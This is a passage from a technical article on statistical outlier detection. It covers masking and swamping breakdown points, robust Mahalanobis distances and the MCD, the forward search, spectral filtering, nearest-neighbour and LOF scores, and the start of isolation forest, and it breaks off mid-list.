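Schultze and Pawlitschko worked out the breakdown points of several tests for exponential data. The exponential distribution, a common model for lifetimes, has one unknown parameter, its mean θ, and all its outliers are large values. In a sample of 15, with α̃ at 5%, the outlier region begins at 5.68θ.

Inward tests start with the most extreme point. The classical version, due to the statistician William Cochran, divides the largest value by the sample mean. A very distant outlier cannot mask a nearer one, because the test flags the distant one and removes it. Outliers can defeat the procedure only if the first step misses the largest of them.

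Coincident outliers are the best arrangement for making the test fail. For a given largest value, the ratio of that value to the mean is smallest when all the other outliers are equally large, because this makes the mean as high as possible. As k coincident outliers move away from the other points, the ratio approaches N/k. If N/k is no greater than the test's critical value, the test finds none of them at any distance.

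For a sample of 15, the critical value at the 5% level is about 5.02. Two coincident outliers give a limit of 7.5, so the test detects them if they are far enough away. Three give a limit of 5, which is below the critical value, so the test can miss them at any distance. The critical value rises slowly with sample size, and the share of outliers needed for the test to miss them falls from 20% in a sample of 15 to 14% in a sample of 100 and about 10% in a sample of 1,000, tending to zero as the sample grows.

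The median-based version divides the largest value by an estimate of θ, 1.4427 times the median. While outliers are a minority, the median stays within the range of the normal values, so the ratio grows without limit as the outliers move farther out. If half the sample lies at one distant point, the ratio falls to about 1.39, far below any reasonable critical value. The masking breakdown point is therefore 1/2.

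The mean-based and median-based tests both have a swamping breakdown point of at least 1/2. A normal point is bounded in size, so even the mean-based test stops flagging it when the level is strict enough. The mean-based inward test is instead vulnerable to masking.

Outward tests, which begin with the least extreme suspected outlier, change the ranking. Schultze and Pawlitschko proved that all four outward tests they examined have masking and swamping breakdown points of at least 1/2, including the one that uses Cochran's mean-based ratio. Breakdown points alone therefore cannot distinguish a mean-based outward test from a median-based one. The mean-based test does well because the core of the sample contains no outliers at the first step, so the first distant outlier stands out against it.

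### The largest outlier that can go unflagged

Davies and Gather found that robust rules and outward tests both reach the highest possible breakdown points, but that robust rules do better in a more detailed worst-case analysis, which compares them by their largest nonidentifiable outlier. For a given share of outliers below the breakdown point, this is the most extreme outlier that a rule can still miss, over all placements of the outliers.

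Schultze and Pawlitschko's formulas give its expected size for inward tests. For a sample of 15 at the 5% level, the values are as follows, in multiples of θ.

| Outliers among the 15 | Mean-based inward test | Median-based inward test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| 3 | no limit | 10.4 |
| 5 | no limit | 14.5 |
| 7 | no limit | 27.6 |

The mean-based test is slightly better against a single outlier. The median-based test has a finite limit as long as the outliers are a minority, but with seven outliers that limit is almost five times as far out as the edge of the outlier region. A breakdown point of 1/2 guarantees only that the rule will catch an outlier that is far enough away.

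The values from 41 to 58 show the same thing. With 12 outliers present, the median-based rule doesn't flag any value up to 109, so it would miss 12 values of 105 even though they would form an obvious separate cluster on a plot. The guarantee that Costa and Hennig prove for their own robust method also covers only sufficiently extreme outliers. Replacing a limited number of observations cannot stop the method from identifying them.

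The worst arrangement of outliers for an outward test is a string rather than a cluster. Each outlier lies at the point where the test just fails to reject it, which allows the next one to lie even farther out without being rejected. Dixon's outward test divides the gap between a point and its lower neighbour by the size of the point. With a critical value of 0.56, typical of Schultze and Pawlitschko's worked example, each outlier can be about 2.3 times as large as the one below it, and these factors multiply along the string. With nine outliers in a sample of 20, the largest outlier that Dixon's test can miss is thousands of times θ, while for the median-based and Cochran outward tests it stays below 80θ.

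Analysts can also fix the size of the error and ask how many bad points would cause it. Ke and Avella Medina (2026) do this for estimates and hypothesis tests in *The Threshold Breakdown Point* because they consider traditional breakdown analysis too pessimistic. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest share of contamination that can shift a result by a stated amount. The same approach can be applied to a detection rule. To hide a cluster at 100 from the median-based rule above, an attacker would have to add 11 points, or 38% of the resulting sample. This is more informative than the 50% needed to hide a cluster at any distance.

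Schultze and Pawlitschko also simulated outliers drawn at random rather than deliberately placed. For each setting, they drew 5,000 samples of 20 or 50 observations, some of them from an exponential distribution with a mean 13 times larger than that of the rest. Among inward tests, the median-based one found the largest share of outliers, and Cochran's did poorly when there were many. Among outward tests, Cochran's found the most, and the median-based test was unsatisfactory in samples of 20. The inward tests found more outliers than the outward ones when there were few. When there were many, the inward tests sometimes misclassified more than 15% of the normal points, because their later steps use critical values calculated for clean data. The outward tests usually misclassified less than 10%.

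Rules with the same breakdown point can also give very different results on real data. Schultze and Pawlitschko applied eight tests to 15 measurements of how long an insulating fluid withstood a high voltage. The median-based inward test flagged seven values, the most it allows. Of two other inward tests with breakdown points of 1/2, one flagged a single value and the other flagged none. Schultze and Pawlitschko suggest that the data may not follow an exponential distribution, in which case the seven flags would be due more to the choice of model than to unusual measurements.

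They report that Cochran's inward test found no outliers either, but this appears to be a mistake. The critical value they list, 6.31, corresponds to a significance level of about 0.7%. At the intended 5% level, the critical value would be about 5.02, and the largest measurement's ratio of 5.23 would exceed it.

A detection rule can catch moderate outliers by judging several robust scores together. Bagdonavičius and Petkevičius compute scores from the median and a robust estimate of scale, then check whether each of the five largest is too large for its rank. By their formulas, in a sample of 100 at the 5% level, a lone outlier must score about 4.2 to be detected, but five points that each score above about 2.4 are enough for the test to detect outliers. They report that this method had the highest power in most of their simulations.

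### Comparing rules at the same false positive rate

A rule can improve its masking breakdown point by flagging more points, and a rule that flagged everything would have no masking at all. Lowering the threshold of the mean-based rule from 3 to 2 doubles the share of outliers needed to hide them all, from 10% to 20%, but it also raises the share of normal points beyond the threshold in clean bell-shaped data from 0.27% to 4.6%.

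*Robust Nonparametric Multivariate Outlier Identification* (Serfling, 2008) therefore compares the masking breakdown points of four scores for data with several variables, at a fixed false positive rate. The first score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre relative to the spread and correlation of the data. The second is a new variant of it based on quantiles. The other two use depth, a measure of how centrally a point lies in the data. Halfspace depth is the smallest share of the data on one side of any line or plane through the point. Projection depth is based on the direction, out of all possible directions, in which the point looks most extreme.

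Of the four methods Serfling compared, the Mahalanobis distance and projection depth resisted masking better than the other two when used with a threshold to flag outliers. All four were suitable for ranking points from most to least unusual.

With one variable, the halfspace depth of a value is the share of the data at or beyond it, on whichever side has less. A rule that flags every point with a depth below 0.5% will flag 1% of normal points. But if outliers at a single value make up 0.5% of the data, their depth is 0.5% however far away they are, so the rule doesn't flag them. The median-based rule can have the same false positive rate, but badly placed points must make up half the data to make it fail.

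## Mahalanobis distances and their robust replacements

A point described by several variables can be unusual even if each of its values is ordinary. Suppose two variables each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but (2, −2) contradicts the tendency of the two variables to rise together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

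MD(x) = √((x − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (x − μ̂))

μ̂ is the estimated centre, usually the mean of each variable, and Σ̂ is the estimated covariance matrix, which contains each variable's variance and each pair's covariance. The distance is 2.05 for (2, 2) and 8.94 for (2, −2).

If the non-outlying points follow a multivariate normal distribution in d variables, their squared Mahalanobis distances approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Analysts commonly flag points whose squared distance exceeds the 97.5th percentile of that distribution, which is 7.38 for two variables and 12.83 for five. This cutoff also flags about 2.5% of the non-outlying points.

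The classical mean and covariance matrix have the same weakness as the mean and standard deviation of a single variable. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the logarithms of body weight and brain weight for 28 animal species, three of them dinosaurs with large bodies and small brains. The dinosaurs stretch the covariance matrix in their own direction so much that their Mahalanobis distances fall close to the cutoff.

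### How a cluster hides itself

Rocke and Woodruff (1996), in *Identification of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, give the expected effect of a cluster of outliers on both estimates. Let the normal points have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. A share ε of the data are outliers with mean μ₀ + μ and covariance Ω. The full sample then has

- mean μ₀ + εμ
- covariance (1 − ε)Σ₀ + εΩ + ε(1 − ε)μμᵀ

A cluster of outliers pulls the mean toward itself and stretches the covariance in its direction. Suppose the normal points have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a very tight cluster containing 10% of the data lies 10 units from their centre. The mean moves 1 unit toward the cluster, and the standard deviation in that direction rises from 1 to 3.15. The cluster is now 9 units from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.86. Moving the cluster to 100 units away raises its Mahalanobis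 distance only to 3.00.

There is an exact upper limit for k coincident points among n. Its derivation uses the hat matrix of regression, H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, where each row of X holds a 1 followed by one point's values. SAS's *Combining Robust Residual and Robust Distance*, a page of documentation from the statistical software company, gives the relationship between the diagonal entries of H and the Mahalanobis distances:

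hᵢᵢ = MDᵢ²/(n − 1) + 1/n

1. H is symmetric and equals its own square, so hᵢᵢ is the sum of hᵢⱼ² over all n points j.
2. If k points coincide, their rows of X are identical, so hᵢⱼ = hᵢᵢ whenever i and j are both among them.
3. The sum therefore contains k terms equal to hᵢᵢ², so hᵢᵢ ≥ k·hᵢᵢ² and hᵢᵢ ≤ 1/k.
4. Substituting this into the relationship gives MD² ≤ (n − 1)(1/k − 1/n).

For n = 100 and k = 10, the limit is 8.91. With five variables the cutoff is 12.83, so the rule cannot flag any of the ten points, however far they lie from the rest of the data.

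With one variable, this is the square of the formula that Chamness and Traylor found for disk drives. The limit does not depend on the number of variables, but the cutoff rises as variables are added, so a smaller group of outliers can go undetected. The table shows how many coincident outliers are enough to stay below the 97.5% cutoff in a sample of 100, wherever they lie.

| Variables | Cutoff for squared distance | Coincident outliers needed |
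|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.02 | 17 |
| 2 | 7.38 | 12 |
| 5 | 12.83 | 8 |
| 10 | 20.48 | 5 |
| 20 | 34.17 | 3 |

A large enough cluster of outliers can even have smaller Mahalanobis distances than the normal points. Rocke and Woodruff show that this happens, on average, when distant coincident outliers make up more than 1/(d + 1) of the data, where d is the number of variables. With five variables, that share is one sixth. If 20 of 100 points coincide, their squared distances are at most 3.96. All 100 squared distances add up to d(n − 1) = 495, so the other 80 average at least 5.20.

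*High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) describes data from a Philips factory in the Netherlands that made thin metal parts for television sets. Engineers measured nine characteristics of 677 parts from a new production line. The classical distances showed only a few isolated outliers above the cutoff of 4.36. Robust distances showed that parts 491 to 565 formed a strongly deviating group, and that production had also changed after the first 100 parts. The engineers investigated both changes and were able to interpret them. If the 75 parts in the deviating group had been identical, none could have had a classical distance above 2.83.

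### The minimum covariance determinant

A robust distance uses the Mahalanobis formula, but with a centre and covariance matrix that a minority of outliers cannot control. Hubert and colleagues point out that finding such estimates and finding the outliers are nearly the same problem, since solving either one solves the other. They start with the estimates because finding enough good points is easier than finding every bad one.

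The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator, which Rousseeuw introduced in the 1980s, uses the h points out of n whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much space a cloud of points fills, so these are the h most tightly concentrated points. Their mean estimates the centre, and their covariance matrix estimates the spread after it is multiplied by a correction factor, because the most concentrated points vary less than the whole normal population.

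The analyst chooses h. Setting it just above n/2 gives a breakdown point of about 50%. Setting it to 0.75n, as Hubert and colleagues typically do, lowers the breakdown point to 25% but makes the estimates more precise.

A sample of 100 has about 2.4 × 10²³ subsets of 75, far too many to check. The standard algorithm, FAST-MCD, searches for a good subset instead:

1. Draw d + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
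2. Compute the distances of all n points using these estimates, and keep the h nearest points.
3. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of those h points, and again keep the h points nearest to the new centre. Repeat this concentration step until the subset stops changing.
4. Start again from many other random draws, and keep the result with the smallest determinant.

A concentration step cannot raise the determinant. The squared distances of a subset of h points average exactly d when computed with the subset's own mean and covariance matrix (using divisor h). The next subset contains the h points nearest by these distances, so its average is at most d. Replacing the old mean with the new subset's mean, while keeping the old covariance matrix, cannot raise that average. If S₁ and S₂ are the old and new covariance matrices, the eigenvalues of S₁⁻¹S₂ therefore average at most 1, so their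 product, det S₂/det S₁, is also at most 1.

Concentration steps can expel outliers from a contaminated start, but they can also settle on a subset that still contains some, so the algorithm needs many starts. A random draw of d + 1 points has a probability of about (1 − ε)^(d+1) of containing no outliers. This probability is 53% with 10% outliers and five variables, but only about one in 46,000 with 40% outliers and 20 variables.

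A final reweighting step recovers much of the information in the points outside the subset. The analyst computes robust distances from the initial estimates, gives weight 1 to every point within the 97.5% chi-squared cutoff and weight 0 to the rest, then recomputes the mean and covariance matrix. This leaves the breakdown point unchanged. With h = 0.75n and ten variables, Hubert and colleagues report that in large clean samples the reweighted mean is 94% as efficient as the classical mean, and the reweighted covariance matrix is 88% as efficient as its classical counterpart. The analyst then computes final distances from the reweighted estimates and usually compares them with the same cutoff.

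An older estimator, the minimum volume ellipsoid (MVE), uses the smallest ellipsoid that contains h points. Van Aelst and Rousseeuw, in *Minimum Volume Ellipsoid*, apply it to four properties of 62 samples of pulp fibre. At most two samples look slightly unusual by their classical distances, but the robust distances show two far outliers and seven less extreme ones. The MVE is less precise than the MCD on clean data, but outliers generally bias it little when their fraction is below its breakdown point, which helps in detecting them.

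The outliers that robust distances reveal may be valid data. In a survey of the night sky, Hubert and colleagues found that the classical distances of 132,402 objects appeared to come from a single population. Robust distances split the objects into two groups, which astronomers identified as mainly stars and mainly galaxies.

### The forward search

The MCD requires the analyst to choose h before seeing how many outliers there are. The forward search avoids this by fitting subsets of increasing size. The version in *Finding an unknown number of multivariate outliers* (Riani, Atkinson and Cerioli, 2009) starts with a small subset of points that do not look outlying when plotted on any pair of variables. At each step, it computes the distance of every point from the current subset of m points, then takes the m + 1 nearest points as the next subset. Usually one point joins, but sometimes several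 join while others leave.

At every step, the analyst records the distance of the nearest point outside the subset. This distance changes gradually while normal points are joining the subset, and jumps when the nearest remaining point is an outlier.

Riani and colleagues illustrate the method with six measurements on each of 100 forged Swiss banknotes. They ran 10,000 searches on simulated clean data to find the range of distances to expect at each step. In the real data, the distance rose to a large peak when the subset contained 85 notes. It then fell because the remaining notes formed a loose cluster, and each one added to the subset pulled the estimates toward the others. An analyst who looked only at the final fit would see much weaker evidence of outliers.

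To find where the outliers began, Riani and colleagues compared samples of 84, 85, 86 and 87 notes with the ranges for clean samples of those sizes. The first 85 notes were consistent with a single population, but the 86th was well outside the 99% limit. They concluded that 15 notes were outliers, perhaps the work of a second forger.

A search involves many comparisons, so crossing a 99% limit once is weak evidence of an outlier. Over 1,000 steps, a clean sample would cross it about ten times on average. If the steps were independent, the chance of no crossing would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The formal version of the test therefore requires a stronger signal before it starts looking for the first outlier.

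### The Hawkins-Bradu-Kass data

In 1984, Hawkins, Bradu and Kass constructed a dataset that shows masking and false flags in the same regression. It has 75 observations of three explanatory variables (x₁ to x₃) and a response (y). Points 15 to 75 have small values of all four variables. Points 1 to 14 are leverage points, which can strongly affect the fit because they lie far away in the explanatory variables. Points 11 to 14 are good leverage points because they follow the same relationship as points 15 to 75. Points 1 to 10 are bad leverage points because their responses are about 10 where the relationship predicts values near 0.

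Least squares gives the fit y = −0.39 + 0.24x₁ − 0.33x₂ + 0.38x₃. The ten bad points pull the fit toward them, so it predicts responses of roughly 4 to 9 for the good points 11 to 14, whose actual responses are close to 0. The fit therefore hides all ten bad points and wrongly flags these four good ones.

Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1990) analysed these data in *Unmasking Multivariate Outliers and Leverage Points*, which proposed plotting robust residuals against robust distances. The robust residuals come from a fit that ignores the largest residuals, such as least trimmed squares, which minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. The table compares the classical and robust approaches. Its classical distances and robust results come from SAS's *The ROBUSTREG Procedure*, which uses least trimmed squares and the MCD. The least-squares column gives each residual divided by its own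 estimated standard error. The usual cutoffs are 2.5 for absolute residuals and 3.06 for distances.

| Point | Least-squares residual | Classical distance | Robust residual | Robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.2 to 2.1 | 1.86 to 2.33 | 17.0 to 18.9 | 29.4 to 32.9 |
| 11 | −3.7 | 2.45 | 0.04 | 36.6 |
| 12 | −4.5 | 3.11 | −0.09 | 38.0 |
| 13 | −2.9 | 2.66 | 1.08 | 36.9 |
| 14 | −2.6 | 6.38 | −0.79 | 41.1 |

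The classical distances identify only points 12 and 14 as unusual in the explanatory variables. Six of the ten bad leverage points have smaller classical distances than point 16, a normal observation with a distance of 2.15. The robust distances identify all 14 leverage points, but an analyst also needs the robust residuals to separate the bad ones from the good ones, points 11 to 14.

The ten bad points also create a relationship that the other data do not support. The least-squares fit accounts for about 60% of the variation in y, but when SAS removed the ten points and fitted the rest, none of the three slopes differed significantly from zero.

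The same data show why the search for a clean subset matters. SAS's *Example 12.6 Hawkins-Bradu-Kass Data* computes the MVE by checking all 1,215,450 starting subsets of four points. The criterion the program was minimising stayed at 51.1 through the first half of the search, then fell to 6.3 and finally to 5.9. About 57% of the subsets contain at least one of points 1 to 14. If the program checked the subsets in numerical order, which would fit these figures, the criterion fell when the program reached the first subsets containing none of those points.

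This is an artificial and unusually clear example. The robust distances of the leverage points are about ten times the cutoff, and real outliers are often much closer to it. SAS's *Robust Regression Examples*, which analyses the same data, advises treating only points substantially beyond the cutoff as outliers.

### Too many flags on normal data

The main objection to robust distances is that they flag too many normal points. R. Dennis Cook and Douglas Hawkins raised it in *Outliers Everywhere* (1990), a published reply to Rousseeuw and van Zomeren.

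Part of the problem comes from testing every point separately. At the 97.5% cutoff, a clean sample of 200 points produces five flags on average, and more than 99% of such samples produce at least one. *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection* (Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani, 2011) points out that this would make the method impractical for detecting fraud in European Union trade data, where investigators have to check hundreds of transactions in each of thousands of markets. The paper calls any false flag swamping, but in a clean sample these flags are ordinary false positives.

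Making the cutoffs stricter to account for the number of points tested does not solve the problem. Riani and colleagues made this adjustment to several tests based on robust distances, aiming to flag any points in only 1% of clean samples. The actual rate was often much higher, and reached 88.6% in one case.

The remaining error comes from the chi-squared distribution, which treats the centre and covariance matrix as known. A point that took no part in the estimation had no chance to pull the estimates toward itself, so its distance tends to be larger than that distribution predicts. Cerioli and colleagues give the exact distribution of the squared distance when the analyst estimates the centre and covariance matrix from m other normal points:

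((m² − 1)d / (m(m − d))) × F, where F follows an F distribution with d and m − d degrees of freedom.

With ten variables and 50 points, a new normal point has a 13% chance of exceeding the chi-squared cutoff, instead of the intended 2.5%. The correct cutoff for the squared distance is about 30 rather than 20.5. The formula for this cutoff does not apply exactly to the MCD, because the MCD chooses its points for being close together. Hardin and Rocke (2005) observe in *The Distribution of Robust Distances* that robust distances approach the chi-squared distribution very slowly as samples grow.

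Statisticians have proposed several corrections:

- Rousseeuw and van Zomeren (1991), in *Robust distances*, found cutoffs by simulating clean samples.
- Hardin and Rocke approximated the distribution of the distances. Cerioli and colleagues consider this often too imprecise for the extreme cutoffs that testing many points requires.
- Cerioli, Riani and Atkinson published simulated cutoffs in 2009 that control false alarms well even with 50 points and ten variables, though they may miss more real outliers.
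- In 2010, Cerioli derived separate distributions for the points that the reweighting step keeps and those it removes. One of his rules allows more false flags, but only after strong evidence that the sample contains some outliers.

Riani and colleagues report that the forward search controlled false alarms better than many of its competitors and found outliers more often than any other method they compared. They designed the forward search themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

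A cutoff that works on clean data can also be too high when there are many outliers. Rocke and Woodruff consider 600 normal points and 400 outliers in 20 variables, and assume that the detector has found the right shape for the normal data. If it sets the scale by matching the median distance to its expected value, it uses the 500th smallest distance, which is five sixths of the way through the 600 normal points instead of halfway. Every distance therefore comes out about 14% too small. A cutoff of 6.73, meant to flag one normal point in 1,000, flags about five in a million, and the detector misses outliers with computed distances between 5.80 and 6.73. To correct this, Rocke and Woodruff re-estimate the mean and covariance matrix from the points that pass the first cutoff.

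### Tight clusters close to the normal data

Robust distances can also fail when the points used to estimate them include the outliers. Rocke and Woodruff found that, for a given size and displacement, outliers are hardest to detect when their cloud has the same shape as the normal data, and that tighter clouds are even harder to detect. Exact duplicates are the hardest to detect by distance from the centre, but an analyst can easily find them by comparing points with one another.

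Juan and Prieto tested four detection programs on tight clusters of outliers in *Using Angles to Identify Concentrated Multivariate Outliers* (2001). Each sample had ten times as many points as variables, and the cluster's standard deviation was a tenth of the normal data's. They placed the cluster at two or four times the radius that contains 95% of normal points. The table shows how often two of the programs found every outlier in 100 samples with 10% outliers. The Stahel-Donoho method scores each point in the direction where it looks most extreme, much like the projection depth in Serfling's comparison.

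| Variables | Distance of cluster | FAST-MCD | Stahel-Donoho |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.65 | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 13.31 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 8.56 | 16% | 77% |
| 10 | 17.11 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 11.21 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 22.42 | 0% | 100% |

More random starts would probably not have helped the MCD in the 20-variable samples, because a subset that includes the cluster can have a smaller determinant than one that doesn't. If a share δ of the subset lies at a single point at distance k from the normal centre, the determinant changes by a factor of roughly (1 − δ)^d × (1 + δk²), where d is the number of variables. The cluster increases the variance in one direction but reduces it in all the others.

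In the samples of 200 points with 20 variables, the smallest subset the MCD can safely use has 110 points, of which the 20 outliers would make up 18%. At a distance of 11.21, including the cluster multiplies the determinant by about 0.43. In the five-variable samples at a distance of 6.65, it multiplies the determinant by about 3.3, so the MCD excludes the cluster. Including the outliers also lets the MCD leave out more of the outermost normal points, which makes the determinant smaller than this calculation suggests and may explain why the MCD still failed at a distance of 22.42.

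This is consistent with the MCD's high breakdown point, because the factor always exceeds 1 when the cluster is far enough away, and the MCD then excludes the cluster.

Juan and Prieto also examined in detail one sample with 20 variables and 20 outliers. All four programs missed every outlier, and FAST-MCD and one other program would have flagged many normal points. Here the cluster caused the false flags, so this was swamping in the strict sense. Juan and Prieto recommend checking angles as well as distances, because the points of a tight cluster all lie in nearly the same direction from the centre, while normal points, after rescaling, spread evenly in all directions.

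### Many variables and spectral filtering

The MCD needs more points than variables, and Rousseeuw and Hubert say it works best with more than five times as many points as variables. For more than about 20 variables, they recommend other methods. One is robust principal component analysis, which reduces the data to a few directions. Another blends the covariance matrix of the chosen subset with a fixed matrix, which keeps the determinant above zero even when there are more variables than points.

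With very many variables, even knowing the normal points' centre and covariance matrix exactly may not be enough to detect outliers one at a time. Suppose the normal points have d independent variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their squared distances from the centre average d, so nearly all the points lie about √d away. For d = 10,000, nearly all are within a few units of 100. An attacker who sets every variable to 1 creates a point exactly 100 units from the centre, with each value only one standard deviation from its mean.

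If such points make up a share ε of the data, they shift the mean by ε√d, although none of them lies at an unusual distance. With 1% of the data and 10,000 variables, the shift is 1 unit. Using the median of each variable instead gives a slightly larger shift, because each median moves by 0.0127, which over all the variables amounts to a Euclidean distance of 1.27. Identical copies would be easy to spot, but the attacker could vary the points at random and still cause a shift of similar size.

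Spectral filtering detects the joint effect of the planted points. It uses the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure the variance along its main directions. In the example, normal points have a variance of 1 in every direction, but the planted points raise it to about 100 along the diagonal on which they lie. The filter works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
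2. If the variance in that direction is close to what normal points would produce, stop and use the mean of the remaining points.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies along that direction, remove or down-weight the points that lie too far out, and repeat.

Along the diagonal, the planted points lie 100 units from the normal centre, while normal points rarely lie more than 5 units from it.

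The method works because outliers cannot shift the mean far without increasing the variance. To shift the mean by Δ, a share ε of the points must lie an average of Δ/ε away in that direction, which adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. If the variance exceeds 1 by no more than λ in any direction, the remaining shift is at most about √(ε(λ + ε)). For ε = 1% and λ = 0.1, that is 0.03 units instead of 1.

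With a classical Mahalanobis distance, Σ̂ would include the same extra variance. The bound for coincident points would then limit the squared distance of each planted point to 99, while the average for the whole sample is close to 10,000.

Spectral filtering requires knowing how much the normal points should vary. In many real datasets, normal points vary far more in some directions than in others, and a filter designed for equal variance would discard normal points. If the covariance matrix of the normal points is unknown, estimating it requires stronger assumptions about the shape of the distribution and far more data.

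The sample must also be large relative to the number of variables. In a clean sample of n points in d variables, the largest variance is about (1 + √(d/n))². With 10,000 variables, that is 4 for 10,000 points and 1.21 for a million, so a small sample can hide a moderate shift. The guarantee also depends on how rarely normal points take extreme values. For bell-shaped data, the remaining error can be nearly proportional to ε. If the analyst can assume only a limit on the variance, the error is of the order of √ε, or about a tenth of a standard deviation when 1% of the points are bad.

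## Nearest-neighbour, density and isolation scores

Mahalanobis distances, classical or robust, measure how far a point lies from a single centre, but many datasets have more than one. If half the normal points lie near 0 and half near 100, an outlier at 50 lies at the mean and has the smallest distance of any point. Nearest-neighbour and density scores avoid this problem by comparing each point with the points around it. Isolation scores avoid it by counting the random cuts needed to separate a point from the rest. All of these scores are still open to masking, and whether a group of outliers is masked often depends more on its size than on its distance from the normal data.

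### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The k-nearest-neighbour score of a point is its distance to the k-th closest other point. The analyst chooses k and flags points whose score is above a threshold.

Suppose the normal values are the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and six outliers lie at 40.0, 40.1 and so on up to 40.5.

| Outliers present | k | Scores of the outliers | Scores of the normal values |
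|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 5 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 3 to 5 |
| Five (40.5 deleted) | 5 | 20 to 20.4 | 3 to 5 |
| All six | 6 | 20 to 20.5 | 3 to 6 |

With k = 5, each outlier has five close neighbours, so the outliers get the lowest scores in the data. Deleting one of them makes the other five detectable, because their fifth-nearest neighbour is then the normal value 20. This is masking in the strict sense. Any tight group of at least k + 1 outliers can be masked in this way, at any distance from the normal data.

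Raising k to 6 exposes the whole group, but a larger k can also give high scores to small groups of normal points. Suppose the data include eight more normal values, from 80 to 87. With k = 8, each has only seven companions, so its eighth neighbour is an outlier and its score jumps to at least 39.5. The analyst needs a k at least as large as the biggest group of outliers but smaller than the smallest group of normal points. If a rare kind of normal behaviour produces fewer points than an attack does, no such k exists.

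The other drawback of a larger k is lower contrast between outliers and normal points. With k = 1, a lone outlier at 25 scores 5, while the normal value 1, at the opposite edge of the data, scores 1. With k = 10, the outlier scores 14 and the normal value scores 10.

The false flags on the eight normal values are not swamping, because they would remain if the analyst deleted the outliers. Outliers cannot cause swamping under this score while k and the threshold stay fixed, because adding a point can only reduce a normal point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour or leave it unchanged.

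In *Mass*, Ting, Tan and Liu argue that distance and density scores cannot accurately rank clustered anomalies. The example supports this for k = 5 but not for k = 6, so the claim depends on the neighbourhood size. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) shows this dependence explicitly for a group of anomalies beyond the edge of one-dimensional data. The gap required to detect the whole group with a nearest-neighbour score grows in proportion to k, but if k is too small, the group may be labelled normal.

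### Comparing a point's density with its neighbours'

A single distance threshold also fails when normal groups have different densities. In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues give an example with 400 points in a sparse cluster, 100 in a dense cluster and two outliers. One outlier, o₂, lies just outside the dense cluster.

Suppose points in the sparse cluster are 5 units from their nearest neighbours, while o₂ is 3 units from the dense cluster. Any distance threshold low enough to flag o₂ also flags the sparse cluster, so avoiding those false positives means missing o₂. Both errors come from applying one distance threshold to clusters of different densities. They are not masking or swamping, because they would occur even if o₂ were the only outlier.

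The local outlier factor (LOF) that Breunig and colleagues propose compares each point's density with the density around its neighbours. For a point p, the calculation has four steps:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of p, including any ties for the last place. Breunig and colleagues call this number MinPts.
2. For each neighbour o, take the larger of two distances: the distance from p to o, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. This is the reachability distance. It smooths out random differences among points that are very close together.
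3. Average these reachability distances and take the reciprocal. The result is the local density of p.
4. Divide each neighbour's local density by that of p, and average the ratios. The average is the LOF of p.

A point deep inside a cluster has about the same density as its neighbours, so its LOF is close to 1 whether the cluster is sparse or dense. Suppose the reachability distances from o₂ to its neighbours run from 3 to 4, and those from its neighbours to their own neighbours run from 0.5 to 0.75. The LOF of o₂ then lies between 3/0.75 = 4 and 4/0.5 = 8. A threshold of 2 would flag o₂ and accept points deep inside the sparse cluster.

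Unlike the plain distance score, a score that compares densities can let outliers swamp normal points. This can happen with the earlier normal values from 1 to 20 and k = 5 if the six outliers move closer, to 24.0 through 24.5.

| Outliers present | LOF of the outliers | LOF of the normal value 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.13 |
| One, at 24.0 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Six, from 24.0 to 24.5 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 2.76 |

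With a threshold of 1.5, the rule flags a lone outlier at 24.0. When all six outliers are present, it flags none of them and flags only the normal value 20. The outliers mask each other because each has five neighbours with local densities as high as its own. They swamp the 20 because the outlier at 24.0 is one of its five nearest neighbours and has more than nine times its local density.

If a point has at least k exact duplicates, its average reachability distance is also zero, which makes its density infinite. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting neighbours at distinct locations.

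### Choosing the neighbourhood size for LOF

Breunig and colleagues use clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points to show how strongly LOF depends on k. Points in the largest cluster always have an LOF close to 1. Points in the cluster of 10 are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35. From k = 36, the neighbourhoods of points in the cluster of 35 start to include points from the cluster of 10, and the two clusters behave roughly alike. The points in the cluster of 35 become outliers only at k = 45, when the neighbourhoods of the combined group start to include points from the cluster of 500.

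So LOF may not expose a group even when k is slightly larger than the group, especially when another small group lies nearby. Breunig and colleagues acknowledge that whether the 35 points should count as outliers depends on the application.

"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" recommends computing LOF over a range of neighbourhood sizes k and ranking each point by its highest value. The lower end should be at least 10, to limit random fluctuations, and 10 to 20 worked well for most of the paper's datasets. The upper end should be the largest number of close-together points the analyst would be willing to call outliers. Taking the minimum instead of the highest value could hide a group of outliers completely, and taking the mean could dilute their scores.

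Applied to three statistics for ice hockey players, with k from 30 to 50, this ranking put Vladimir Konstantinov first, with an LOF of 2.4. An earlier distance-based method had identified him as the only outlier. This agreement is reassuring, but the example does not test LOF on clustered outliers.

### Isolation by random cuts

Isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, uses neither distances nor densities. It cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each point from the others. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, describe the standard algorithm:

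1. Draw a random subsample of ψ points.
2. Choose one variable at random, then choose a cut at random between that variable's smallest and largest values in the subsample.
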